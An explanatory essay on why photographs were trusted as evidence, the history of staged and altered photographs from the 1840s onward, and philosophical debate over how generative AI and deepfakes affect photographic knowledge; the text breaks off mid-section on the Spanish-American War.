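# How reliable photographs were before generative AI, and how AI changes the cost of forging them

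## What photographs were trusted to prove, and the ways they can mislead

A photograph is a picture that light from a scene leaves on a sensitive surface. In the nineteenth century that surface was coated paper or metal, later film, and now it is usually an electronic sensor. The first practical processes became public in 1839, and people soon treated photographs as close to proof that a person had existed or an event had happened. Just as quickly, photographers began to stage scenes, retouch negatives and combine several pictures into one.

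In the 2020s, generative models became a common new way to fake photographs. These AI systems produce or edit pictures from written instructions or example images, and they can make a convincing photograph of an event that never happened. How much this changes depends on how much a photograph could prove before, and on why people trusted photographs more than drawings.

### Light instead of a hand

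William Henry Fox Talbot, the English inventor of one of the earliest photographic processes, could not draw. At Lake Como in October 1833, he tried sketching with a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a view. The results were so poor that he began to wonder whether light itself could leave a picture on the paper. In *The Pencil of Nature* (1844), a book of early photographs with commentary, he stressed that the plates were made by optical and chemical means alone, without help from anyone who could draw.

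Talbot thought the camera would record a chimney-pot or a chimney-sweep as impartially as the Apollo Belvedere, a famous ancient statue. It would also record details the photographer hadn't noticed. Examining a print with a magnifying lens, he might find a placard on a wall, or a distant clock showing the hour of the exposure. Talbot also thought photographs might serve as evidence in court. In the text accompanying a photograph of china ornaments, he imagined a thief stealing the collection and the owner producing the "mute testimony" of the picture. He left it to people with legal training to say how a judge and jury would respond.

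Philosophers now call the idea behind these remarks the causal theory of photography. As Cavedon-Taylor (2021) describes it in *Arrangement and Timing*, a photograph gets its content from the world, while a drawing gets its content from what its maker believes or experiences. If a painter and a photographer both hallucinate a dog in an empty room, the painting will include the dog but the photograph won't. For the same reason, Leland Stanford went to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge to find out whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground. A painter could only have painted an opinion. Cavedon-Taylor's other example, which has no equivalent in drawing, is the photobomb, where a passer-by or animal spoils a picture without the photographer noticing.

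Philosophers disagree about how much of our trust in photographs this theory explains. Even if it is right, it covers only the step from the scene in front of the lens to the image on the plate. Somebody chose or built the scene beforehand, and somebody may retouch the plate or write a caption afterwards. People's beliefs and motives can influence any of these choices.

### An old saying and its old critics

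People began to doubt photographs almost as soon as they began to trust them. In *Photography* (1857), the English critic Elizabeth Eastlake described the claim that photography holds up a mirror to nature as "usually as triumphant as it is erroneous". She was objecting to inaccurate tones, not fraud. The plates of the day reacted strongly to blue light and weakly to red and yellow, so deep blue came out pale and golden yellow came out dark. If a landscape was exposed long enough to show the trees, the sky turned white and the clouds disappeared. Yet in the same essay Eastlake called photography a "sworn witness", because she thought it excellent at supplying the public with facts quickly and cheaply. The two views are compatible because a picture can get the tones of a face wrong and still show whose face it is.

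The proverb dates from about the same time. *"The camera doesn't lie" ("The camera never lies")*, an entry on Barry Popik's website of phrase histories, gives dated examples. In Dion Boucicault's play *The Octoroon* (1859), a photographer recalls telling customers who complained about their noses that "the apparatus can't mistake". The exact words "the camera cannot lie" appear in an American magazine in March 1867, where the writer attributes them to photographers and replies, "Perhaps not, but like the telegraph, the operator may." A photographic annual of the 1870s already treats the saying as ironic, and in 1895 a woodworking journal said that the camera doesn't lie, "or at least not very much".

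By 1897, the *New-York Tribune* was prematurely declaring the old belief that the camera cannot lie dead, according to PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025). In a 1909 speech reproduced in *Photo Tampering throughout History*, the photographer Lewis Hine told a social work conference that the average person still "believes implicitly that the photograph cannot falsify", although he and his audience knew that "while photographs may not lie, liars may photograph". Nobody was polling the public, so this evidence consists of quotations from professional writers and people who worked in photography. It does establish that the saying was never accepted in print without challenge.

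The best early criticism is *The Photograph As False Witness*, which the *Albany Law Journal* reprinted from the British *Photographic News* in December 1886. It describes a dispute over "ancient lights", the English right to keep daylight that a building has long enjoyed. The defendant had a photograph that showed the plaintiff's building large and sunlit, with the new wall small at the far edge. The plaintiff's solicitor expected to lose, but a photographer he knew suggested taking another picture. They borrowed an extremely wide-angle lens and took the photograph from a particular roof in late afternoon. In their picture, the wall loomed over the plaintiff's premises and its shadow blacked out the windows. Nobody retouched either picture. The article advised that courts should seldom accept a photograph without testimony from the person who took it and some independent evidence that it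 was truthful.

### Four ways to mislead

Forgery, in a broad sense, is making, altering or presenting a picture so that viewers believe something false about what it shows. There are four ways to do this. Hippolyte Bayard, a Paris civil servant who had invented his own photographic process, had tried two of them by about 1860.

Staging means arranging a scene before the camera so that an unaltered photograph misleads. In October 1840 Bayard photographed himself slumped under a sheet with his eyes closed. On the back of the final version he wrote that the viewer was looking at the corpse of M. Bayard, who had drowned himself because the government had given so much to his rival Louis Daguerre and nothing to him. *The 19th-Century Selfie Pioneer* (Migdol, 2024) describes the picture as a joke and a protest, and hardly a fraud. But it showed, little more than a year after the public learned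 of photography, that an accurate photograph of a living man could pass for a picture of a corpse.

Alteration means changing a real photograph after it is taken, by hand, in the darkroom or with software. Around 1860 Bayard joined two negatives of himself, one seated and one standing, so that he seems to be talking to his double. Portrait studios routinely altered faces directly on the negative. *Faking It* (Fineman, 2012), a history of manipulated photography before digital editing, finds that nearly every trick people associate with Photoshop, including slimming waists and removing people, was in use long before the program's release in 1990.

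Fabrication means making a photograph-like picture of something that no camera recorded. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and visual evidence, describes a case from May 2023, when a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. Officials denied that anything had happened, and the stock market dipped briefly while the picture circulated.

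The simplest way to mislead with a photograph is to miscaption it, presenting a real, unaltered picture with a false place, date or description. For example, during a storm someone might post a ten-year-old photograph of a flooded street, captioned with the name of another town and that day's date.

Only alteration and fabrication falsify the image itself. Staged and miscaptioned photographs show exactly what the camera recorded, so an examiner who studies every pixel will find nothing wrong. The categories can overlap, as in Bayard's photograph of a drowned man, which needed both the pose and the note on the back to deceive. The two photographs of the wall are closest to staging, because the photographers completed the deception before they opened the shutter and the image stayed untouched. The fit is a little awkward, since they chose the lens, position and time of day but nobody arranged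 the wall.

### How a generative model makes a picture

Most current image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures and add random speckle, or noise, to each one step by step until nothing recognisable remains. They train a neural network (a program with a huge number of adjustable settings) to reverse this process one step at a time. A second component, a language encoder, converts the captions into numbers so that the network also learns which sorts of pictures go with which words. When a user types an instruction, the system starts from pure noise. The network removes the noise gradually, at each step moving the result towards pictures that suit the instruction, until a clean image is left. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing and expand it at the end. Users can also supply reference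 images, such as photographs of a particular person, or ask in ordinary conversation for a change to one part of the result. Wu and colleagues note that commercial products differ in their details.

Talbot wanted pictures that required no skill in drawing, and a generative model provides them without recording light from a real scene. If Stanford had asked one for a galloping horse, the position of the hooves would have depended on the training pictures and the wording of his request, and he would have learned nothing about how horses gallop. Generated pictures can surprise the person who requested them, much as Talbot's prints surprised him. They can include details nobody asked for, such as a clock on a distant tower, but the time on that clock is not a record of when anything happened.

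An image generator can also use a real photograph as a reference or edit one directly, so part of its output may still derive from light that a camera sensor recorded. The line between alteration and fabrication is therefore less sharp in practice than the definitions suggest.

### Three separate questions

When people ask whether a picture is real, they may be asking whether a camera made the file, whether anyone changed it afterwards, or whether the claim attached to it is true. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

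| Picture | Did a camera make it? | Did anyone change it? | Is the claim true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayard as a drowned man | Yes | No | No |
| Old flood photograph with today's date | Yes | No | No |
| Two negatives joined into one scene | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generated explosion at the Pentagon | No | No original to change | No |
| News photograph, brightened for print | Yes | Yes | Yes |
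| Generated illustration of a crash that did happen | No | No original to change | Yes |

Knowing how an image or video was made does not establish whether its claim is true. In China, someone published a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, accurately labeled as AI-generated. The authorities still detained the publisher because the emergency was false. Wu and colleagues use the case to argue that origin and truth need separate checks.

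Forensic scientists have long had to make a similar distinction. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes where a trace came from and what somebody did. It warns experts that confusing such questions can mislead a court into the wrong verdict. The temptation to confuse them is strong with photographs, because technical tests can often address only the question about the file, while the viewer cares about the claim.

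### How much a picture should move belief

The same guidance offers a way to measure what a picture contributes to that last question. Forensic experts express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. For a photograph, this is how much more probable it is that the picture would exist if the claim were true than if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(picture exists, given that the claim is true) ÷ P(picture exists, given that the claim is false)

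To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that for claims of a certain kind, a matching picture exists for 50% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The 1% covers every way a false claim can get a picture, whether through staging, alteration, fabrication, miscaptioning or honest mistakes. A true claim is then 50 times as likely to have a picture as a false one. If a claim seemed as likely true as false beforehand, a matching picture raises the odds that it is true from 1:1 to 50:1, a probability of 50/51, or about 98%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 claims, half of them true, 250 true claims and 5 false ones have a picture, so 250 of the 255 pictures accompany a true claim.

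A missing picture is also evidence, though much weaker. Half of the true claims have no picture, compared with 99% of the false ones, so the ratio for a missing picture is 50 ÷ 99, or about a half. This lowers belief in a claim from 50% to about 34%.

How likely a claim is after someone sees a photograph depends heavily on how likely it was beforehand. If an outlandish claim starts with one chance in a thousand of being true, the same photograph, with the same ratio of 50, raises that to just under 5%. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to explain this, because listeners easily take "this evidence is fifty times more probable if the claim is true" to mean "the claim is fifty times more likely to be true than false". Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

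Philosophers have used the same comparison of probabilities to explain the effect of fakes. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that realistic fake videos reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains Fallis's snake analogy. The venomous coral snake's colouring warns predators, but some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colouring. Where king snakes are present, the pattern is weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Similarly, a genuine photograph becomes weaker evidence when convincing fakes become more common, whatever tool people use to make them.

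A ratio also applies to a particular claim, and one photograph can support several claims to very different degrees. The plaintiff's picture in the 1886 story was strong evidence that there was a wall, since nobody could easily have taken it otherwise. It was very weak evidence that the wall blocked the building's daylight, because with the right lens and the right roof, the solicitor could have got much the same photograph whether or not it did.

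## Why philosophers disagree about what made photographs trustworthy

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a photograph supports a claim, but it does not explain why photographs used to be better evidence than drawings. Some philosophers credit the camera, because it copies a scene regardless of what the photographer believes. Others credit the people who take, edit and publish photographs, and the penalties they face for cheating. The disagreement matters for generative AI, which can produce a photograph-like picture without a camera but leaves newspapers and their rules in place.

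### Seeing through a photograph

Kendall Walton published the boldest account of photography in 1984. He held that anyone who looks at a photograph literally sees its subject across time, much as a sailor with a telescope sees a ship across a distance. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) explains this view using two pictures of Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, whom Friedrich Keyl painted in oils in 1861 and William Bambridge photographed in 1865. On Walton's account, someone who looks at the photograph sees Looty herself, while someone who looks at the painting sees only a picture of her.

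Walton called photographs "transparent" for this reason. His argument, as Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), restate it, goes roughly like this:

1. A photograph depends on the scene. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different.
2. This dependence does not pass through anyone's beliefs, as the example of the hallucinated dog showed.
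3. Photographs preserve real similarities. People confuse a husky with a wolf in a photograph, as they do in life, because the animals look alike. A reader is more likely to confuse the word "wolf" with "golf".
4. All of this is also true of ordinary sight, mirrors and telescopes, so looking at a photograph is a way of seeing.

Few philosophers accept Walton's conclusion, although *Seeing Through Photographs (2021)* still defends it as literally true. His premises could explain much of our trust in photographs even without it, but they describe photographs that nobody has altered. Catharine Abell points out that painting over a photograph can break its dependence on the scene. Walton's argument explains why an untouched photograph is good evidence, but not how a viewer can know that a photograph is untouched.

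People seem to look at photographs roughly as Walton described. Crippen (2023), in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, reports a simple experiment with two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. When asked who was in the paintings, people answered "Jesus" without hesitation and did not mention that the artists might have used models. With the stills, they mostly tried to name the actors.

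### Photographs as carriers of information

The usual objection to Walton, made by Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll, is that to see a thing you need some idea of where it is in relation to you, and a photograph doesn't give you one. Walton replied that someone looking at a carnation through a long chain of mirrors surely sees it, despite having no idea where it is.

Cohen and Meskin repair the objection by dropping any requirement about what the viewer believes. They require only that the process carry information about the object's location, even if the viewer can't use it. The image in the mirrors changes if someone moves the carnation. But if you carry a photograph of your grandmother across the room, her direction from you changes while the picture stays the same, so by their test you do not see her through it.

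"Information" has a technical meaning here. A thermometer carries information about a room's temperature because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer reads 72 than when it reads something else. This is true whatever anyone believes. A photograph carries information in the same sense about how things look, but not about where they are. Cohen and Meskin think this makes photographs unusually useful, since we often want to know how something looks when we can't get near it.

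An accurate portrait also carries this information, but nobody treats portraits as evidence in the same way. Cohen and Meskin explain the difference by how viewers sort pictures. A viewer recognises a photograph as a photograph and believes that photographs as a type are informative. When she sees an accurate portrait, she recognises it only as a portrait, and she knows that portraits often flatter. The drawings in a bird guide are an exception, because birdwatchers recognise them as a type and trust that type. *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a later reply to the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, states explicitly that people give weight to a picture only if they can recognise it as belonging to a type they believe to be informative.

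I think this is the account that fits generated pictures best.

A genuine photograph still carries the same information it always did, but a viewer who can't tell it from a generated picture can no longer recognize it as the type of picture they trust. Cohen and Meskin partly anticipated this in 2004. They wrote in a note that darkroom trickery had always been possible, but photographs stayed informative because standard practice avoided it. They called that norm contingent and thought cheap digital editing might change how people regard photographs.

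### Knowledge without taking anyone's word

Cavedon-Taylor's *Photographically Based Knowledge* (2013) starts from a different question, namely what sort of knowledge pictures provide. Philosophers use "testimony" for anything we learn because somebody tells us. To learn from a painting, a viewer has to rely on the painter's honesty and skill, as she would rely on a speaker's, but she need not rely on a photographer in this way to learn from a photograph. She usually believes what she sees in the photograph without reasoning her way to it, unless she has some reason to doubt it. Cavedon-Taylor concludes that photographs give perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge.

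Rini describes seeing, in a Berlin gallery, Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento, in Sicily. She had been to Agrigento, and something about the painting bothered her. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted the temple from an angle that does not exist. She immediately trusted the photograph over the painting, much as she would have trusted a second visit.

Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a 2024 survey of the field, borrows a further argument from Richard Moran. If a photographer says he isn't presenting his picture of the park as a true record of what happened there, the picture is still as good a record as before. But if a speaker says she wasn't really asserting what she said, her words stop being a reason to believe anything. The contrast is good, but it holds only if the photographer isn't admitting that he edited the picture.

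Cavedon-Taylor recognized a weakness in his own view. In a 2013 passage that Rini quotes, he allows that awareness of digital manipulation might thoroughly erode trust in photographs. Viewers would then need positive reasons to think that a reliable process had produced a photograph, and what they learned from it would rest on inference.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini builds a larger argument on this account, mainly about sound and video. She calls them an "epistemic backstop", meaning that they support the rest of what we know from one another. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie after the event. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

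More often, Rini thinks, the chance of a recording keeps people honest. In May 2017 Donald Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. A month later Trump admitted that he had none. Many observers then found Comey more believable, because he had spoken knowing that tapes might turn up.

Her case against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with machine learning) has four steps:

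1. A source can check testimony only if its own authority does not come from testimony.
2. Recordings have had this independence, because people learn from them by perception.
3. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, they must either trust whoever made a recording or estimate the chance that it is fake.
4. A recording that depends on trust in its maker is one more piece of testimony, and cannot settle a dispute between witnesses.

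Rini expects the damage to come from public quarrels over whether recordings are real, even if nobody believes a fake. After such quarrels, a guilty speaker can dismiss a genuine tape as fake (the "liar's dividend").

Photoshop poses a difficulty for Rini's view, because people had known for decades that anyone could doctor a photograph, and no collapse followed. Rini answers that still photographs may already have lost their special status, and that people had been relying on video to back them up. When a photograph from late 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for the video. She also thinks that how quickly a forgery can be made matters. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters found two videos from different angles, which were convincing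 partly because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight.

### A change of kind or of degree

Don Fallis reaches a milder conclusion from similar worries. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, he uses Brian Skyrms's definition of information to argue that fakes reduce the information in videos. The definition compares the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio, and the bigger the gap between them, the more information a recording carries. On this view, fakes reduce the amount of knowledge a recording gives without changing the kind.

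The invented figures from the likelihood-ratio example illustrate how large this effect can be. Half of all true claims still have a matching picture, and a claim still starts at even odds. Only the number of false claims with a matching picture changes.

| False claims with a matching picture | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a pictured claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 5% | 10 | 91% |
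| 25% | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

At 5%, a photograph is still good evidence, though someone who needs to be nearly certain now has to check it. That is a real loss because, as Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing*, people have limited time and energy and need some sources they can trust without much checking. In the last row, the photograph gives the viewer no evidence.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) finds Fallis's account reassuring because a "merely quantitative" change does not support the idea that we are losing touch with a common reality. The table suggests that this is too quick, because a change of degree can go all the way to zero. Whether it does depends on the numbers, not on a definition.

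Two cases from Taylor Matthews, described in Cavedon-Taylor's survey, bring the two views closer together. In the first, a radiologist looks at a genuine scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. His belief is true only by luck, so it seems wrong to call it knowledge. Now suppose the hacker altered just one scan, and the radiologist is looking at a genuine one. Most people would say that he does know the patient has no tumour. If they are right, the number of fakes matters even to someone who cares only about whether viewers have knowledge. Fallis's change of degree might then become Rini's change of kind once it goes far enough.

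### Trust in a practice

Dominic Lopes offered a different explanation in *Four Arts of Photography* (2016). He noted that digital editing was already easy, yet there had been no catastrophe. He attributed this to the rules of newsrooms and forensic laboratories, where manipulating a photograph "is unprofessional, and is punished".

Habgood-Coote turns this into a general theory with the help of Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments. When you read a thermometer you aren't taking any particular person's word. You are still relying on the people who designed it, calibrated it and looked after it. Goldberg calls this dependence diffuse. Habgood-Coote argues that cameras are no different:

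1. What we learn from photographs rests on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing them.
2. People have broken the rules of that practice throughout its history, and in some periods and genres they did so routinely.
3. Viewers learned a great deal from photographs anyway.
4. So a practice can provide knowledge in spite of a lot of cheating, and deepfakes add to the cheating without changing what kind of knowledge it is.

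Anyone who thinks deepfakes ruin photographic knowledge has to explain why earlier fakery didn't. Habgood-Coote says there was never a golden period when recordings were straightforwardly accurate. Even undoctored colour photographs misrepresented people with darker skin, because manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film against pale-skinned models until the 1980s.

He also doubts Rini's first premise. Witnesses can check one another, and perhaps that is mostly what has kept them honest. If so, losing an independent check would be less of a disaster than she fears.

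The history shows that there was no golden age of reliable photographs, but Rini's argument doesn't depend on one. She grants that skilled fakers with enough time and money could produce convincing videos long before machine learning. Her argument requires only that faking was rare and hard enough for people to reasonably ignore it. Photographic practice also can't fully explain why photographs were trustworthy. Habgood-Coote notes that archaeologists' drawings are also produced under a well-regulated practice, and he is right that they deserve trust. But an archaeologist can draw only what she notices, whereas Talbot's camera recorded a clock he had overlooked. The rules against manipulation are valuable largely because they preserve what the camera recorded. Cohen and Meskin make a similar point in their note.

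### Whether the practice survives cheap forgery

Part of Habgood-Coote's reassurance no longer holds, because it relied on how bad deepfakes were when he submitted his paper in June 2022. In one of Volodymyr Zelensky, the head sat off-centre on the neck, and in one of Vladimir Putin, the teeth appeared and disappeared. Good fakes needed large sets of images, considerable computing power and often a skilled impersonator. At least for still pictures, a forger can now replace most of this with a written instruction.

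Generative AI does less to weaken Lopes's argument, since he assumed from the start that manipulation was easy. It partly weakens the account given by Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga (2022), whose paper Cavedon-Taylor summarises. They list several things that keep photographs reliable, including the expense of faking, the punishment of harmful fakes and a common interest in photographs being informative. Generative models remove much of the expense but leave the other factors in place.

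How much that matters depends on who is thinking of cheating. Forging a picture pays when

gain > cost of making it + (chance of discovery × penalty)

Suppose a forged picture would be worth £1,000 to whoever made it (all these figures are invented). A staff photographer with a career worth £200,000 and a 5% chance of being caught stands to lose £10,000 on average, so she has good reason to stay honest even if the forgery is free. The owner of an anonymous account has no career to lose, so only the cost of making the picture deterred him. If that cost fell from £2,000 to a few pence, the forgery would become worth making.

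So the kind of practice Lopes describes can survive even when forgery is easy, provided that its members have something to lose and a reasonable chance of being caught if they cheat. In this example, the photographer's incentive to stay honest disappears if the chance of discovery falls below 0.5%. The penalties can be severe outside journalism too. Crippen mentions an Indian couple who were banned from Everest and lost their jobs as police officers for faking a picture of themselves on the summit.

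Habgood-Coote's own test case is the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography (2023)*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, treats it as the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes. Faking was routine, and photographers argued about it until they had a professional identity that ruled it out. This is encouraging, but the evidence concerns what photographers said to one another and tells us little about how far newspaper readers trusted the pictures in the meantime. Those photographers also worked for a limited number of publishers, who could refuse to hire them.

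Some philosophers hope that fakes will stop deceiving people once they are common enough. Atencia-Linares and Artiga extend Fallis's snake analogy to make this point. If harmless snakes that mimic venomous ones become too common, predators stop heeding the colours and the disguise no longer works. Crippen similarly expects people to return to the critical habits they needed before photography, which he calls "a decidedly old turn". Cavedon-Taylor is unconvinced, because a fake can damage someone through association even when nobody believes it. He also compares deepfakes to internet trolling, which became normal without becoming harmless and grew into practices such as publishing people's private details. The snake analogy raises another problem, because when predators ignore the colours, venomous snakes lose their protection too. Similarly, people with genuine photographs would no longer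 be believed.

Oliver Laas (2023) disagrees with Habgood-Coote about what people trusted. In Cavedon-Taylor's summary, Laas thinks we trust machines themselves, not just the people behind them, and that we show this when we get angry with a device that fails us. If so, deepfakes would end our default belief in recordings, whatever professional photographers do. Laas proposes to remedy this with a tamper-proof log of each recording's history, so even on his view people would have to rebuild the trust deliberately.

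### Pictures from strangers

Many of the photographs people see online come from strangers who belong to no profession and have agreed to no rules, and the practice account helps least with these. Habgood-Coote suggests making "deepfake" a term of abuse, as "faker" became among photographers, and cites a 2014 campaign in which Black women used the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose accounts impersonating Black people. But shame has much less effect on someone who can simply open another account than on someone who values their standing in a community. Habgood-Coote would also ban the forums where people share deepfake techniques, take down the open-source tools and remove the financial incentives for deepfake pornography.

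Keith Raymond Harris (2021), again in Cavedon-Taylor's summary, gives the more practical answer that a video on its own may lose much of its value, but one from an appropriate source, such as a careful broadcaster, need not. The source has to do the extra work of checking what strangers send in, and may end up using less of it. Harris accepts that many viewers trust the wrong sources, but replies that this problem is much older than deepfakes. In 2024, he argued against leaving the judgement to AI detectors, partly because viewers would give up some autonomy in deciding what to believe.

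Ranking sources is probably the best advice available to viewers, but giving it means accepting much of Rini's argument. Habgood-Coote acknowledges in a footnote that, from Rini's point of view, anyone who gives this advice has effectively conceded that deepfakes changed the status of video. Viewers who follow it are now asking who vouches for a recording, as they would with testimony.

That change harms some people more than others. Rini points to smartphone videos of American police brutality against Black people, which let their makers confront a public that would otherwise have disbelieved them. A bystander with such a video did not need a reputation, because viewers could see for themselves what had happened. If viewers want a trusted organisation to vouch for the video, the bystander has to persuade that organisation first.

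## Documented forgeries from the 1840s to the 2010s

Lopes and Habgood-Coote both argue from history that photographs stayed useful even though people cheated with them from the start. Fineman documented the cheating in a 2012 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, with some 200 photographs from the 1840s to the 1990s. She told an interviewer that she chose pictures that looked like ordinary photographs but had been significantly changed after the exposure. This rule excludes miscaptioned photographs and nearly all staged ones, which can mislead without any darkroom skill.

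These cases show that certain tricks were possible, how people did them and often why. They can't show how common forgery was, because a forgery enters the record only when somebody finds the original, notices a mistake or confesses, and nobody knows how often that happens. Two hundred known cases would imply 2,000 forgeries if one in ten comes to light, and 200,000 if one in a thousand does. The undetected forgeries were probably also better made than the known ones.

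### How people altered photographs in the darkroom

For most of photography's history, a camera produced a negative, a piece of glass or film on which bright things appeared dark and dark things appeared clear. To make a print, the photographer laid the negative on light-sensitive paper and shone light through it. The paper darkened under the clear parts, which restored the original tones. Anyone could change the picture by altering the negative, the printing process, or the finished print.

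Retouchers in portrait studios removed wrinkles by drawing on the negative with pencil. A wrinkle is dark on the face, so it appears as a clear line on the negative. Pencil filled the line and let less light through, which made the wrinkle print too pale to see. Scraping the negative with a knife darkened the print instead. Tucher (2017), in *I believe in faking*, a history of the American debate over altered photographs, quotes a portraitist who wrote in 1897 that he saw no harm in making a customer of sixty look thirty, since the customer was paying.

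Multiple exposure means opening the shutter on the same plate two or more times before developing it. Black cloth reflects so little light that it leaves the plate almost unchanged, so a photographer can pose a person against it and then add another scene, or the same person again, to the dark area. The French stage magician Georges Méliès used this method to play all seven members of an orchestra in a 1900 film. A short exposure makes a figure look transparent, and in the 1860s William Mumler sold bereaved Americans photographs of such figures, which he said were the spirits of their relatives.

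Combination printing solved the problem of the blank skies that Eastlake complained about:

1. The photographer exposes one negative long enough to record the land, which leaves the sky white.
2. He exposes another briefly, to record the clouds.
3. He prints the land on a sheet of paper while a mask covers the sky.
4. He swaps the negatives, covers the land, and prints the clouds on the same sheet.

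The clouds could come from a different place or day. Gustave Le Gray used one cloud negative for three seascapes in the 1850s, as Fineman told PBS NewsHour in *What Did We Do Before Photoshop?* (2012). Muybridge, known for his photographs of a galloping horse, kept a stock of clouds and moons to add to his views of the American West, so those views aren't evidence of the weather, though they are good evidence of a mountain's shape.

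To make a photomontage, a forger cut figures out of several prints, pasted them onto a background, painted over the joins and photographed the result. The new negative had no paper edges and could produce any number of copies. William Notman, who ran a chain of portrait studios in Canada, employed dozens of technicians to build large group portraits from sitters who had posed one at a time. The New York Review of Books, in a review of Fineman's exhibition, describes Notman's 1877 picture of railway engineers, who seem to have paused for a portrait while surveying. People often mistook these group portraits for records of real gatherings.

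### Appert's Crimes of the Commune

In the spring of 1871 a revolutionary government called the Commune held Paris for about two months before national troops retook it. Both sides killed prisoners. Soon afterwards Eugène Appert, a Paris portrait photographer, issued nine pictures under the title "Crimes of the Commune".

Appert photographed the streets after the fighting and hired actors to pose for the killings separately. According to Habgood-Coote, Appert then replaced the actors' heads with heads from photographs of real communards, set the figures into the street scenes and painted over the joins. He sold these composites as prints and postcards, with captions that named the people present. One caption gives the time of a massacre of Dominican friars as half past four on a specific day in May.

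Communards really had shot priests, so people who came to believe this from Appert's pictures were right. But he made no pictures of the national troops' bloody reprisals, so viewers could not learn about them from his work.

It is hard to tell who was fooled by Appert's pictures. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Recreations of the Fall of the Paris Commune* treats the French government's later ban, for "disturbing the public peace", as proof that they worked as propaganda. But pictures can disturb the peace even if nobody believes they are real. The American Museum of Photography's *Photographic Fictions* argues that the public would have accepted a similar montage of a Commune atrocity as a documentary photograph, because it was on photographic paper in the usual mount. Habgood-Coote is more cautious, saying only that people who knew nothing of darkroom tricks probably took Appert's pictures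 seriously. A historian in the 1930s mistook them for genuine photographs of staged scenes.

### Bodies and cannonballs

Nineteenth-century plates were too slow to record a battle, so war photographers photographed the aftermath, and some of them rearranged it. At Gettysburg in July 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan dragged corpses, rifles and other props into better compositions. They also photographed one group of bodies from two angles, labelling them as Union dead in one picture and Confederate dead in the other. Tucher takes this from William Frassanito's study of the battlefield photographs. It was the first full account of what the two men had done, and it was published in 1975, 112 years later.

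Gardner may have thought that moving a body was no worse than asking a sitter to turn his head, but he had no similar excuse for the captions.

It is less clear whether Roger Fenton staged his photograph from the Crimean War. In April 1855 he took two pictures of a road near Sevastopol from the same spot, one with cannonballs all over the road and one with cannonballs only beside it. The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015) presents the scene as posed, and many writers have assumed that Fenton had the balls scattered for effect. If he took the picture with the balls on the road first, however, soldiers may have cleared them away before the second. The film-maker Errol Morris investigated the order of the pictures in 2007. Several small stones on the slope lie lower down in the picture with the balls on the road. Stones roll downhill, so the picture of the empty road was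 probably taken first.

We still don't know from this who moved the balls, or why. Whether or not Fenton moved them, the balls had landed in that valley, so the picture is good evidence of heavy gunfire there, but poor evidence of what a traveller would have found on the road that morning.

### Newspaper pictures finished by hand

Before the 1880s, newspapers could not print photographs, so an engraver copied each one by hand, often improving it. The halftone process, which breaks a photograph into dots that a printing press can reproduce, made the engraver unnecessary, but art departments kept drawing on the pictures. In 1884 Stephen Horgan, an American pioneer of the process, wrote in the *Photographic News* that very few photographs had enough "spirit" to print as they were. Newspapers altered all of them, he said, "to a greater or lesser degree".

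Horgan's "all" is the closest thing to an estimate of how often photographs were altered in this period, but he didn't base it on a count. He also grouped together cropping, sharpening a blurred edge and inventing a bystander, which have very different effects on what a reader believes.

Readers may have expected little besides touched-up photographs. Tucher finds that many of them preferred drawings to the murky halftones of the day. The drawings were often guesswork, and probably less accurate than a touched-up photograph. In 1897 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported, without disapproval, that the *New York Herald*'s artists no longer went out with reporters but stayed in the office and worked out from the story what the scene must have looked like.

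### A sea battle in an inch of water

The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, and by late April the United States and Spain were at war. Theatres wanted films of the war, but according to the Center for History and New Media's *Early Cinema and the Spanish-American War*, nobody managed to film the fighting in Cuba because soldiers now fired from cover at long range and cameras were very heavy. One company's camera ran on more than 2,000 pounds of batteries.

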